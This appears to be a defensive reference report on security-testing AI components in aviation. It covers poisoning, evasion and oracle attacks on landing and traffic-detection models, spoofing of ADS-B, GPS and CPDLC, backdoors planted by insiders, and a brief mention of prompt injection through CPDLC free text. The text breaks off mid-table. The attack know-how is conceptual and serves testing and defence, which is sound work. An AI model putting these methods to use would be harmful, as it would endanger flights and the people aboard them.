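# Stress testing and penetration testing of AI in aviation for cyber vulnerabilities

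## What AI is used in aviation, and what does testing it for cyber weaknesses involve?

Stress testing and penetration testing of artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation are two ways to find out how someone could make the machine-learning parts of aircraft, air traffic control and airline systems fail. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into or misuse a system to find exploitable weaknesses. For example, a manufacturer might hire a team to try to get from a maintenance laptop into the computer that runs a landing aid. A stress test is a search for conditions, natural or hostile, under which a system fails. An engineer might run thousands of simulated approaches, changing the haze and sun angle each time, until the same landing aid miscalculates the runway's position.

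An AI component is the part of an aviation system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with its immediate input and output processing. An imaginary example, close to real products, is a landing aid for an airliner with two pilots. A camera in the nose films the approach. A neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training, marks the corners of the runway in each image. A short program then turns those corners into a distance and a sideways offset on a cockpit display. The pilots compare these figures with their other instruments and fly the aircraft themselves. The aid only advises and has no connection to the autopilot. Visual landing guidance is the first worked example in the guidance on machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024.

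### How far each use has come

Camera-based landing guidance has reached flight testing. Warwick's *Eclipse Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System* reports trials on the Eclipse 550, a very light jet, using a nose camera both to guide landings and to detect other aircraft. Daedalean, the Swiss company that developed the system, has also flown its software on a Bell OH-58 helicopter. Daedalean's chief executive told Scerri, of the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, that the OH-58 flew a 70-nautical-mile circuit without any satellite navigation signal and finished with optical landing guidance.

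AI that detects other aircraft is nearer to approval. PilotEye, developed by Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne, scans camera images for hazards such as gliders, birds and parachutes and alerts the pilot, as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance equipment. Its approval date has slipped repeatedly. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency's framework would allow a first approval of an AI assistance system in 2025, according to Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. By June 2025 EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had completed two of four audits of the product, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year as the expected approval date. Two months later the drone maker Destinus bought Daedalean, according to AIN's *Drone Developer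 Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). In October 2025 the American pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as under joint certification. Soudain then spoke of a possible approval early in 2026, according to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

There is no public sign that the approval came. EASA (2026) did not mention it when summarising its AI work for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report from the agency's own AI conference that month, does not mention it either. These omissions are weak evidence, so the safest description of the product's status is "in certification, approval unconfirmed".

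EASA's July 2026 certification of a runway-overrun alerting system for Embraer's E2 jets is easy to mistake for this milestone. These systems warn a crew that the aircraft may not stop in the runway remaining, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named them as a likely first AI product. But de Vries (2026), in *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*, relayed Embraer's description of its system as an energy-based calculation of landing performance, with no mention of machine learning.

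Collision avoidance systems with learned components are still at the research stage. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) worked with PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. A network trained to reproduce a table of precomputed advice for every encounter between two aircraft takes up far less memory than the table itself. But the network only approximates the table, so a tester wants to know where the two disagree.

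AI use on the ground is more mixed. On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using a platform called SMART at the three main Washington-area airports to predict and reduce flight disruptions, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (2026). SMART is a planning tool and does not separate aircraft. Speech recognition is closer to the controller's core task. According to ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä*, the German company Rohde & Schwarz showed a product at a 2026 trade fair in Lisbon that transcribes radio traffic, picks out call signs, altitudes and runway instructions, and passes them to the controller's systems. It also compares the pilot's readback with the original instruction. The demonstration does not establish that any control centre relies on the product. Another worked example in EASA's guidance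 is the prediction of climb and descent rates, which helps controllers foresee where aircraft will be.

For maintenance, the same guidance covers detecting damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images and planning corrosion inspections. A later EASA presentation, hosted by ICAO (the United Nations aviation agency), adds help with troubleshooting. It is hard to tell how close these uses are to service, because a workshop tool may never need its own approval. EASA holds that a tool may go without qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. A tampered model wastes time if an inspector still looks at every panel, but it can leave a crack undetected if the inspector skips the panels it passed.

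For drones, an earlier EASA list of use cases, which are not approved products, includes a vision system that checks a delivery pad for objects and support for U-space, Europe's traffic management for drones. But much drone automation involves no learning. *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a system in flight test that generates its own avoidance manoeuvres using the FAA's ACAS-X algorithms. Nothing in the article suggests a trained model. Without one, the system would still need penetration testing, but not tests of learned behaviour.

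Assistants built on language models are the furthest from approval for safety-related work. EASA's 2024 guidance did not cover them, and in September 2026 the agency still classed them as emerging technologies. AVweb's report gives an idea of what developers want to build. The ten finalists in a competition at the conference included a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, a tool that analyses safety reports and one that helps engineers with certification paperwork. All were demonstrations, and AVweb did not specify which of them use language models.

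### EASA's levels and the design assurance levels

Two scales describe how much depends on an AI component. The first, from EASA, covers how the machine and the person divide the work. The last column below applies each level to the landing aid as an example.

| Level | EASA's description | What the landing aid would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Sort recorded approach videos after the flight |
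| 1 | Support for a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | Show the offset from the runway to two pilots |
| 2 | Automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Steer back to the centreline while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | Automated operation with limited or no human intervention in real time | Land the aircraft with nobody in a position to take over |

The landing aid is therefore a Level 1 system, and so is PilotEye, as Hughes noted in *Aerospace Testing International*.

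The second scale is the design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously a company must develop an airborne item. The grade depends on the worst credible effect of a failure. Level A applies where that effect is catastrophic, B where it is hazardous, C where it is major (a significant loss of safety margin or a significant rise in crew workload), D where it is minor, and E where a failure would not affect safety. Daedalean is seeking approval for its traffic detection at level C.

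The scales measure different things, so a Level 1 aid can have a high assurance level if pilots come to depend on it in poor visibility, and a highly automated function can have a low one if its errors have little effect. EASA warns that users may trust an AI system's output too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The two pilots using the landing aid therefore count as a protection only if they would notice a wrong offset in time, and testing has to check whether they would. EASA also expects more evidence, including security evidence, when the risk is higher.

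### Accidental failure and attack

Low sun on a wet runway can wash out the painted markings, and the landing aid may then show a false offset of several metres. Someone might cause the same error by altering the scene beside the runway. The pilots see no difference, but engineers have to reason about the two cases differently.

Engineers can estimate how often low sun and a wet runway coincide and work out whether the resulting error rate is tolerable. Attacks have no such natural rate, because an attacker tries one thing after another, keeps what works and uses it at the worst moment for the crew. Attacks can also invalidate the usual failure calculations for redundant systems. If each of two cameras gives a false reading on one approach in 10,000 and their faults are independent, both will fail on the same approach about once in 100 million approaches. But if both cameras feed copies of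 the same network, one altered scene may mislead both copies at once, so that estimate no longer applies.

The two cases can also overlap, since an attacker can wait for low sun and then add a small disturbance that would have no effect at noon. A stress test that maps a component's natural weak spots is therefore useful to a security team, even if it began as a safety exercise.

Testers classify attacks on AI components by when the attacker acts and what they can access. The earliest is a poisoning attack, in which the attacker changes the training data, or a pre-trained model that a developer builds on, so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, someone with access to an airline's archive of inspection photographs could relabel pictures of corroded panels as sound. A damage detector trained on that archive would learn to pass corroded panels, even if the attacker never had access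 to the detector itself.

An evasion attack changes a model's input during use, without altering the model, so that its output is wrong. For example, markings on the ground could shift the landing aid's estimate of where the runway is. Evasion attacks can also target inputs other than images. False position reports, which some aviation radio links accept without authentication, could cause errors in a traffic predictor's output.

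In an oracle attack, the attacker learns about a model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. For example, someone could buy a second-hand traffic-detection unit, show it thousands of pictures of aircraft on a bench and record which ones produced no alert. This harms no flight, but it reveals which approach angles or paint schemes the unit handles badly. Attackers therefore often use oracle attacks to prepare for evasion attacks.

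All of these need a boundary against which to judge a failure. That boundary is the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the developer specifies that an AI component will work. For the landing aid, it might be daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility, paved runways with standard markings, and a descent angle between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. A wrong offset within those limits is a defect. The developer promises nothing outside them, although the aid should detect that it is outside and blank its display. Vague limits weaken the test, because "daylight" does not specify whether a failure in the glare before sunset counts. Werner's method addresses this problem, and for PYCASX it produced a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same collision avoidance task.

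### Why ordinary software testing does not cover a learned function

Aviation certifies software by traceability. Engineers write requirements, programmers write code for each one, and tests show that the code meets it, including when a sensor fails or sends bad data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that machine learning loses this traceability because the model learns statistical relationships from a large collection of data, and nobody programs each decision. Engineers can write the requirement "find the runway threshold", but no line of code or single network parameter corresponds to it. EASA concludes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it, so both must also be examined.

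Three conventional testing practices are less useful here. One is measuring how much of the code the tests have run. A typical neural network runs a short set of multiplications and additions in much the same way for every image, so testing one image can run nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next.

Another method is to divide the possible inputs into groups that the program treats alike and test a few from each, especially at the edges. A program that sounds a warning below 500 feet needs tests just above, at and just below 500. With a learned function, nobody knows where the edges are. Two images that look identical to a pilot may fall on opposite sides of an edge, and an evasion attack is in effect a search for such a pair. Testing every input is infeasible, since even a modest greyscale image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible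 shades, has 256 to the power of 1,000,000 possible forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits.

The last habit is to infer safety from a long run of successes. Daedalean had gathered about 500 hours of flight-test video for its situational awareness system when Hughes wrote about it. Such recordings can be used to estimate how the system performs on similar flights, but not how badly it could perform when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker's images do not come from the same source as the recordings.

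Conventional tests are still needed for everything around the model, from the camera driver to the file that holds the network's settings, because a fault in any of these can make the system fail even if the network itself has no flaws.

### The record of incidents

In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Aviation Cybersecurity*, the fullest recent public account of attacks on the sector. The auditors knew of no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control, monitor and operate an aircraft. But they said that growing connections between avionics and other systems, on board and outside the aircraft, create more opportunities for such an attack.

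GAO counted 290 cyber incidents across aviation in 2020, 420 in 2021, 562 in 2022, 513 in 2023, 151 in 2024 and 352 in 2025. These are incidents in the aviation subsector reported to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's civilian cyber-defence body, and are not a count of intrusions into aircraft. The totals depend on people's willingness to report as well as on the number of attacks. Either may have contributed to the fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025, so those changes are a poor basis for inferring a trend.

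The reported incidents stemmed from familiar weaknesses, including late software patches, default passwords, unsupported operating systems, insecure supply chains and networks without internal barriers. GAO's list does not include a manipulated model. This offers limited reassurance because aircraft have carried so little machine learning to manipulate, and the clean record of avionics comes almost entirely from conventional equipment. In October 2025, Daedalean still expected its traffic detector to be "probably" the first safety-critical product in civil aviation based on machine learning.

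## How could an attacker reach an AI component?

An attacker can reach an AI component through anything that supplies it with information, often without breaking into a computer. A landing aid has to process whatever its camera captures, and a traffic predictor has to accept position reports from any aircraft that sends them. An attacker can also act long before the flight, when engineers collect training images or mechanics load files onto the aircraft.

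Besides its camera, the imaginary landing aid has three inputs. A satellite-navigation receiver supplies an approximate position, which the aid uses only to pick the right runway from a database. The database lists the width, length and direction of each runway, and mechanics load it every 28 days. They also load the network's settings file whenever the manufacturer issues a new version. The aid has no radio link of its own.

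Other AI components have different inputs, but the routes to them fall into the same few groups.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | AI functions it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | A transmitter within range | Traffic prediction, collision avoidance, speech recognition, assistants that read messages |
| The scene in view | A place that the camera will see | Landing aids, detection of other aircraft, checks of drone landing pads |
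| Files loaded on the ground | A maintenance laptop, a pilot's tablet or the systems that supply them | Any airborne AI component |
| Training data and suppliers | A part in collecting, labelling or supplying data or models | Any AI component |
| The ground network | A foothold at an airline, airport or air traffic service | Disruption planning, maintenance tools, controllers' tools |

### Radio signals

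Much of aviation's radio traffic carries no proof of who sent it. Eliran Almong, chief executive of the aviation security company Cyviation, said in Help Net Security's *Aviation cyber risk sits on the ground* that the designers of several of these radio systems treated the radio channel as the barrier to entry. Software-defined radios, which are inexpensive and can be programmed to transmit almost any kind of signal, have largely removed that barrier.

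An attacker could reach an AI component through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), which aircraft use to broadcast their identity, altitude, speed and satellite-derived position. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013) explained that an attacker can build a transmitter that sends correctly formatted reports of aircraft that do not exist. A learned traffic predictor would receive these reports along with the real ones. So would a learned defence, such as the neural network that *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) proposed for spotting false reports, which makes the detector another target to test.

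Attackers can jam satellite navigation by drowning out the real signal, or spoof it by replacing that signal with a false one. A source in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* said that states have powerful long-range equipment and that other groups can get fairly inexpensive versions. Many aircraft systems use GPS, the American satellite system, so one false signal can affect several at once.

The landing aid uses satellite position only to choose a runway, but a false position can still make it misjudge distance, which it works out from how wide the runway looks. If it selected a runway 60 metres wide when the one ahead was 45 metres wide, it would place a runway 3 kilometres away at 4 kilometres, even though the network had marked every corner correctly.

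Two other systems carry text. The Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS) carries operational messages between aircraft and the ground. Controller–Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) carries controllers' instructions, such as a change of altitude, as standard phrases or free text. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) pointed out that a false CPDLC message is much harder to detect than a false radio call because there is no voice to recognise. Speech recognition could create the same problem in a control centre, since a transcript leaves out the accent or hesitation that might make a controller suspicious.

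In *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs*, Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues (2026) used a software-defined radio to imitate a CPDLC ground station. Working with air navigation service providers and avionics manufacturers, they then tested the attack on certifiable cockpit hardware from Universal Avionics. The attack could send false flight instructions and could also disable the service for every aircraft in radio range. They considered the threat greatest when pilots are busy or communications are already poor. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-71409*, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covers the same type of attack and rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10, with high attack complexity. If an airline added a language-model assistant that read these messages, an attacker could also use their free text for prompt injection.

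### Wireless attacks on collision avoidance

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if the replies suggest a collision. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that pilots must obey at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise. A false alert can therefore cause an aircraft to climb or descend.

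Early work on these attacks used simulation. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) put 30 Airbus A320 pilots in a flight simulator, subjected them to attacks on collision avoidance, instrument landing signals and ground-proximity warnings, and then interviewed them about their responses. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated a ground attacker, without pilots, against the standard code of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Across six airports in the United States and Europe, the attacker had a 40–50% chance of success against all the aircraft in the area. The chance was higher for aircraft between 2,350 and 13,306 feet, in some cases almost double. According to the study, a mid-air collision is unlikely, but disruption would probably spread to many aircraft nearby.

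Four years later, in *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) transmitted attacks, including false aircraft on a collision course, to real equipment in a live, certified aircraft test system. The attacks worked, so the weakness is not a by-product of simplified simulation. But this was still a test system, and aiming at a moving airliner from the ground is harder.

There may already have been a case in flight. *Unknown Target* (CASD Lab, 2026) studied a series of collision-avoidance events near Washington's National Airport. It used each aircraft's encounter to rule out possible transmitter locations, and narrowed the source to 4.3 square kilometres near a restricted zone. The analysis does not establish who was transmitting or whether they meant to trigger alerts, but the events may still be an exception to the clean record of avionics that GAO reported in July 2026.

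TCAS and ACAS X do not depend on machine learning, but a network trained to reproduce a collision-avoidance table would be vulnerable to the same attack. Even if it matched the table perfectly, it could still issue a climb advisory to avoid an aircraft that is not there.

### GAO's audit of radio-dependent systems

On 21 September 2026, GAO published a second audit, on threats to aircraft communications. The auditors compared eight of the FAA's radio-dependent systems with guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats, but it had not completed its assessments of the risks and possible countermeasures, updated its security documents or defined a way to detect all radio threats in real time.

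Seven of the eight systems had no formal risk assessment, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*. *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026), a post on the little-known and openly sarcastic blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that the FAA relied on one general assessment for all its radio-dependent systems. It also reports that four systems still cited a NIST standard that a newer version replaced in 2021, and that five lacked required controls, such as contingency plans or protection against attacks that overload a service.

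A general assessment is a poor starting point for adding an AI component. The developer of a traffic predictor, for example, needs to know which of its data feeds an attacker could falsify, from where and for how long. The answers differ between a radar and a text service.

GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* explains that the FAA can investigate interference only after someone reports it. Suitable monitoring tools exist, but FAA officials cited budget constraints as a barrier to using them. As a result, testers have few recordings of real attacks to replay against a model and no reliable count of how often attacks happen.

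Public incidents show that an attacker may need little access. In 2012 a truck driver passing Newark Airport accidentally interfered with a GPS-based system there. In 2022 false or disrupted satellite signals around Dallas confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. GAO's post attributes the Dallas incident to spoofing, but Bureaucracy Times' account of the full audit mentions only signs of spoofing, so the cause is uncertain.

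GAO also found weaknesses in the authentication and encryption of text messages. It gives the example of a false message cancelling a clearance, which could delay a flight or make it unsafe. GAO's nine recommendations include stronger authentication for ACARS and CPDLC. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine, but the existing links remain vulnerable to false messages until the FAA and the industry change them.

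### Misleading a model without a break-in

Suppose someone on the ground broadcasts ADS-B reports for an imaginary aircraft. The reports place it at 14,000 feet, flying at 280 knots and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. Each report has the right format, and each position is consistent with the last. A learned predictor calculates that the aircraft will reach 11,000 feet in two minutes, where a real airliner is cruising, so the controller turns the airliner away.

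The receiver, predictor and controller have all worked correctly, and the prediction is right for the aircraft described in the reports. Checking that the altitude is within a normal range or using a more accurate predictor would therefore not help.

A second sensor could expose the false aircraft. Primary radar, which detects reflections from an aircraft's body, would show nothing there. Multilateration, which locates a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers, would also help. If the false aircraft's reported position is 10 kilometres from one receiver and 40 kilometres from another, its signal should reach the second about 100 microseconds after the first. If the real transmitter is 20 kilometres from the first receiver and 22 from the second, the gap will be only about 7 microseconds.

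This works because radar and multilateration do not rely on the position in the message. Comparing an aircraft's satellite position with its own ADS-B reports would not detect satellite spoofing, because the reports repeat the same false position.

How much disagreement the check tolerates also matters. Suppose the landing aid compares its sideways offset with satellite position and blanks its display if they differ by more than 15 metres. If satellite position can be wrong by up to 3 metres, an attacker could shift the camera's estimate by up to 12 metres without triggering the check. That is more than halfway from the centreline to the edge of a 45-metre runway. But if the developer cuts the limit to 5 metres, the display will blank on a normal approach when the camera and satellite estimates are each off by an ordinary 3 metres in opposite directions.

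Flights can be disrupted even when a check succeeds. Around Dallas, pilots had a reliable alternative in ground-based navigation and radar guidance, but flights were still delayed. Making two sensors disagree may be enough for an attacker who only wants disruption.

### The scene in front of the camera

An attacker can change what a camera sees without electronic access, but needs a place within its view. That place could be a field beneath the approach for the landing aid, or the customer's own garden for a drone's landing-pad check. The camera's viewing geometry therefore limits the attacker, and calculating a pattern that misleads the network is a separate problem.

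On a normal approach, an aircraft's camera captures the ground at an angle of only about 3 degrees. Suppose the camera covers 60 degrees with 4,000 pixels. A painted square one metre across and one kilometre ahead would appear about four pixels wide but only a fifth of a pixel high. The attacker would have to alter a much larger area or wait until the aircraft was very close. A larger alteration costs more, and airport staff or an earlier flight crew would be more likely to report it.

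### Files, software and command links

Files reach the aircraft through equipment that may be much less secure than the aircraft. Pilots use an electronic flight bag for charts and performance calculations. Almong describes it as an ordinary tablet that is often also put to personal use. Airlines update it over networks they do not control. He regards the wider chain for loading data and software as the greater risk, and claims that most operators cannot verify where a file came from or reconstruct later what they loaded.

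The consequences depend on which systems the file can reach. A false runway database on a tablet might mislead a pilot, while the same file inside the landing aid would directly change its calculations. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) describes separate areas for aircraft control, airline information and passengers. Control systems have the strictest security requirements, but they are not completely separate, because some components that connect them to the ground also serve the passenger areas.

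Brief physical access can also be enough. According to a blog post by Cyviation, researchers from the University of California San Diego and Oberlin College attached a small implant to an exposed Boeing 737 maintenance port within seconds. The implant could take over communications between cockpit electronics. If an AI component took altitude or heading from such a connection, the attacker could falsify those inputs without changing the model.

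Attackers can often reach a drone more directly, through the link that carries its commands. On 31 March 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory on the drone flight-control software PX4 Autopilot. CISA warned that anyone with access to PX4's MAVLink interface, which carries commands and status messages, could run arbitrary commands on the system without cryptographic authentication. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, and Almong gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

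The cause was a default setting. PX4 can require signed messages, but it ships with this option switched off, according to Almong, whose company reported the flaw. In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), CISA reported no known exploitation on the day of publication, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control.

PX4 is conventional flight-control software, but many drones combine such software with a learned vision system. If both run on the same computer, an attacker who can run commands there may be able to replace the vision model's files. The attacker could also fly the drone directly, without changing the model.

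### Training data and suppliers

An attacker can also act before the AI component is built. The landing aid's developer may buy approach videos from flying schools, pay another company to mark the runway corners in them, and start from a network that a third company trained on ordinary photographs. Someone at any of these suppliers could carry out a poisoning attack without going near an airport or aircraft.

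An attacker who takes this route may wait months or years after the change for the first affected flight. They may not know whether the developer kept the altered images or retrained the network on new ones. But if the change survives, every aircraft with that version of the network has the same weakness.

### The ground network and the aircraft

Airlines have limited money and security staff, so they have to decide whether to concentrate on the ground or on the aircraft. Almong argues that almost all actual losses occur on the ground, in systems for reservations, crew scheduling, maintenance and airport operations, and that no aircraft has yet caused a material cyber loss for an airline. This fits GAO's incident record, which includes default passwords and late software patches. His argument also runs against his commercial interest, since his company sells security products for aircraft.

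He still argues against ignoring the aircraft, because it constantly receives data from the ground, including navigation databases, performance figures and software, and airlines have little means of seeing what happens to that data on board. Cyviation benefits if airlines accept this second argument, so the argument needs more independent support than the first. The 737 and CPDLC experiments provide some by showing that attackers can reach cockpit equipment, but they do not show how often anyone tries.

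Controllers and traffic managers may come to depend on recommendations from AI planning tools such as the FAA's SMART. Krell, a commentator quoted by ClearanceJobs (2026), warned that an attack on this planning layer could disrupt routes and force large-scale ground stops. He argued that the gap between an IT outage and a safety event narrows as AI becomes part of traffic management.

An attacker could also reach an AI component in several ways through the ground network. Someone with access to an airline's maintenance system might be able to change a damage detector's training photographs, the model itself or the record of its findings. The FAA is still strengthening its own defences. According to Biometric Update's report on GAO's July audit, the FAA had not applied zero-trust principles across all its operating environments. Under these principles, a network checks every request for access,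 even from a user or computer already inside it.

### A threat model for the landing aid

No team can test every route against every possible attacker, so it begins with a threat model that describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Habler and colleagues divide attackers' capabilities into access, position, knowledge and material. This report includes position under access and material under budget. Position matters in aviation because the same radio may be useless 200 kilometres from an airport but effective beneath the approach path.

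The table describes three attackers that the landing aid's developer might consider. The sums and times are illustrative.

| | Opportunist | Skilled group | Organisation with an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make crews abandon their approaches | Create a false offset at one runway in poor visibility | Put a hidden fault into a whole fleet |
| Knowledge | Brochures and published research | Results from studying a second-hand unit | The network's settings, training data and update process |
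| Access | Public land beneath the approach | The same land, a unit on a bench and a radio transmitter | A data supplier's or maintenance company's systems |
| Budget | A few hundred euros and a weekend | Tens of thousands of euros and several months | Millions of euros and several years |

The opportunist cannot see the cockpit display, so has little idea whether an attempt is working. But this attacker can disrupt an approach without producing a convincing false offset. If the aid blanks its display, a crew that relies on it may abandon the approach, so the developer needs to test how easily changes in the scene cause blanking.

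The skilled group can prepare with an oracle attack on its own unit. It can also spoof satellite navigation so that the false offset passes the aid's comparison check. The pilots may still notice a conflict with the instrument landing signals, unless the group falsifies those too. Many smaller runways lack these signals, so tests there reveal more.

An organisation with an insider could, for example, plant a backdoor in the training data or replace the network's file during maintenance, without having to influence the approach from outside. A digital signature from the manufacturer would help the aircraft reject a replaced file, but it would not protect against altered training data, because the manufacturer would sign the network after training it on that data.

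For each attacker, the team also has to ask whether the network is the easiest target. Someone who can load files onto the aircraft could change a runway's width in the database from 45 to 60 metres and make the aid overestimate the distance by a third. Tests of the network alone would miss this, because the network would still mark the corners correctly.

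## How are the systems around the model penetration tested?

Penetration testers would look for the altered runway width in the landing aid's file loader rather than in its neural network. They treat the aid mostly as ordinary avionics, with a processor, connectors, files and a maintenance procedure. They try to get in through each of these, as they would with a radio or a flight computer, and add some steps because one of the files holds a trained network.

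### Refutation in the airworthiness standards

Avionics manufacturers share a set of security standards. The European standards body EUROCAE publishes them under "ED" numbers, and its American counterpart, RTCA, publishes technically identical texts under "DO" numbers. ED-202A (DO-326A) describes the airworthiness security process, through which a manufacturer shows that an aircraft stays safe when someone interferes with its electronics. ED-203A (DO-356A) describes the methods, including refutation, which is independent testing meant to disprove the claim that a system is secure.

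Butcher (2021), in *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, contrasts refutation with verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements. If the landing aid's loader must reject any file without a valid signature, a verification test gives it an unsigned file and checks that the loader rejects it. A refutation test starts from what an attacker might try, such as cutting the power halfway through the signature check or loading a correctly signed file meant for another type of aircraft. The requirements may not mention either case. Butcher wrote the guide for a British aerospace research programme, and its publisher, AdaCore, sells tools for writing and checking software.

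Refutation comes late in the process, although planning for it starts early. The manufacturer works out what an attack could do to the aircraft, designs protections and makes a preliminary risk assessment. It then verifies the protections, searches for vulnerabilities and uses the results in the final risk assessment. The refutation plan is part of a wider security plan, which the aviation authority normally has to approve unless an attack on the system would have no effect on safety, or a minor effect that the authority agrees to set aside.

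ED-203A has three objectives for refutation. The manufacturer has to search for new vulnerabilities by analysis and test how exposed they are in practice, which may overturn its earlier assessment of them. It also has to keep the test plans and results and explain every discrepancy. Butcher adds that another tester should be able to repeat a recorded test and see the same behaviour.

The standard lists five activities that count as refutation, and Butcher treats the list as open:

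- In penetration testing, people try to exploit a weakness to read or change something of value.
- Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to provoke faults.
- Static analysis examines source code without running it.
- Dynamic analysis monitors a program while it runs.
- Formal proof shows mathematically that a program cannot do certain things, such as write outside its own memory.

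Each of these activities can find flaws that the others miss. A proof might establish that the landing aid never writes outside its memory, but the network could still give the wrong position for the runway. Static analysers raise false alarms and miss flaws, so a manufacturer may put them through aviation's formal qualification for development tools. Scripts that only carry out attacks do not need this qualification.

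Independence here mainly means separating refutation from verification, which ED-203A advises manufacturers to do because verification starts from requirements and refutation from an attacker's perspective. Butcher reads this as a recommendation, not a formal objective, and suggests that manufacturers document how they achieved the separation. He does not conclude that an outside company has to do the work. He also counts automatically generated fuzzing inputs as evidence of independence, since they do not depend on what the designers expect. But someone still chooses which connector to fuzz and for how long, and a programmer who considers the loader safe may choose a different connector, so automation provides only part of the independence that a separate team would.

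It is harder to settle how much testing is enough. The British programme commissioned the guide partly because its members found no guidance in ED-203A on how much refutation is enough. Butcher says the evidence should match the security assurance level of the protection under test. *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (Lomas, 2025) describes this level as a scale from 0 to 3, with 3 the strongest. The scale measures confidence in protection against attack and is separate from the A-to-E design assurance level. Lomas, who writes for the British testing company Pen Test Partners, adds that ED-203A has to cover only systems where an attack could have a major effect or worse. A landing aid developed to level C would qualify.

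The standards cover only what they call intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, so physically smashing a camera is out of scope. It is less clear whether they cover attacks on AI components such as painting markings beside a runway, since the painter never touches the electronics. A developer who wants testers to try this should explicitly include it in the test scope.

### Preparing a test of the landing aid

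Suppose the developer of the imaginary landing aid hires an outside team for six weeks. The developer and the team first agree in writing on the scope and the rules of engagement. The scope covers the unit, its camera, its two loadable files and the laptop that mechanics use to load them, but not the airlines' office networks. The rules ban radio transmissions, so the testers will feed false satellite signals through a cable to avoid misleading passing aircraft. Units used in the test will never be flown. The rules also name the people who can stop a test, and require the team to report immediately any flaw that could affect aircraft in service.

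*Cybersecurity Testing Recommendations*, a position paper from the Aerospace Industries Association, the American manufacturers' trade body, warns that test records could show attackers the weaknesses testers found and the areas they never examined. It recommends non-disclosure agreements, strict control of test equipment that may have recorded proprietary data, and labels that specify how widely each recipient may share a document. It also advises airlines to ask the manufacturer what it has already tested before they plan their own tests.

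The developer then gives the testers the design documents and source code. A real attacker might have neither, but might have years to study a second-hand unit, while the testers have six weeks. Having the code partly makes up for the shorter time. The testers may still spend the first few days without it to see how much an outsider can learn.

For an AI component, the testers also need the file that contains the network's settings, all earlier released versions, and the program that converts the trained network into the form that runs on the aircraft. Conversion often rounds the network's numbers to save memory, which makes the network on the aircraft slightly different from the one the developer trained. The team can run 1,000 approach images through both networks and compare the runway corners they predict. Differences of a fraction of a pixel are normal, but a difference of 20 pixels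 on a few images would point to a conversion error or to tampering somewhere between the training computer and the aircraft.

On the test bench, the team connects a real unit to a power supply, a cockpit display, a source of satellite signals and a computer that plays recorded approaches into the camera input. Developers often build a version of the software with extra checks that catch memory errors as they happen. Butcher warns that this version may not represent the one that flies, which can lack the checks and run at a different speed. The team therefore uses the version with extra checks to find faults, then retests each one on the release version.

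Testers next map the interfaces. Lomas describes breaking equipment down into its assets and connections, including USB and Ethernet ports and the debugging connectors that engineers use during development. The testers also trace where data flows and mark the boundaries between areas with different levels of trust, such as the passenger cabin and the flight deck. For the landing aid, the map might look like this.

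| Interface | What the testers try | What the AI component adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera input | Incomplete, oversized and out-of-order images | The images go straight to the network |
| Satellite position | Impossible positions and sudden jumps | Little, as the position only selects a runway |
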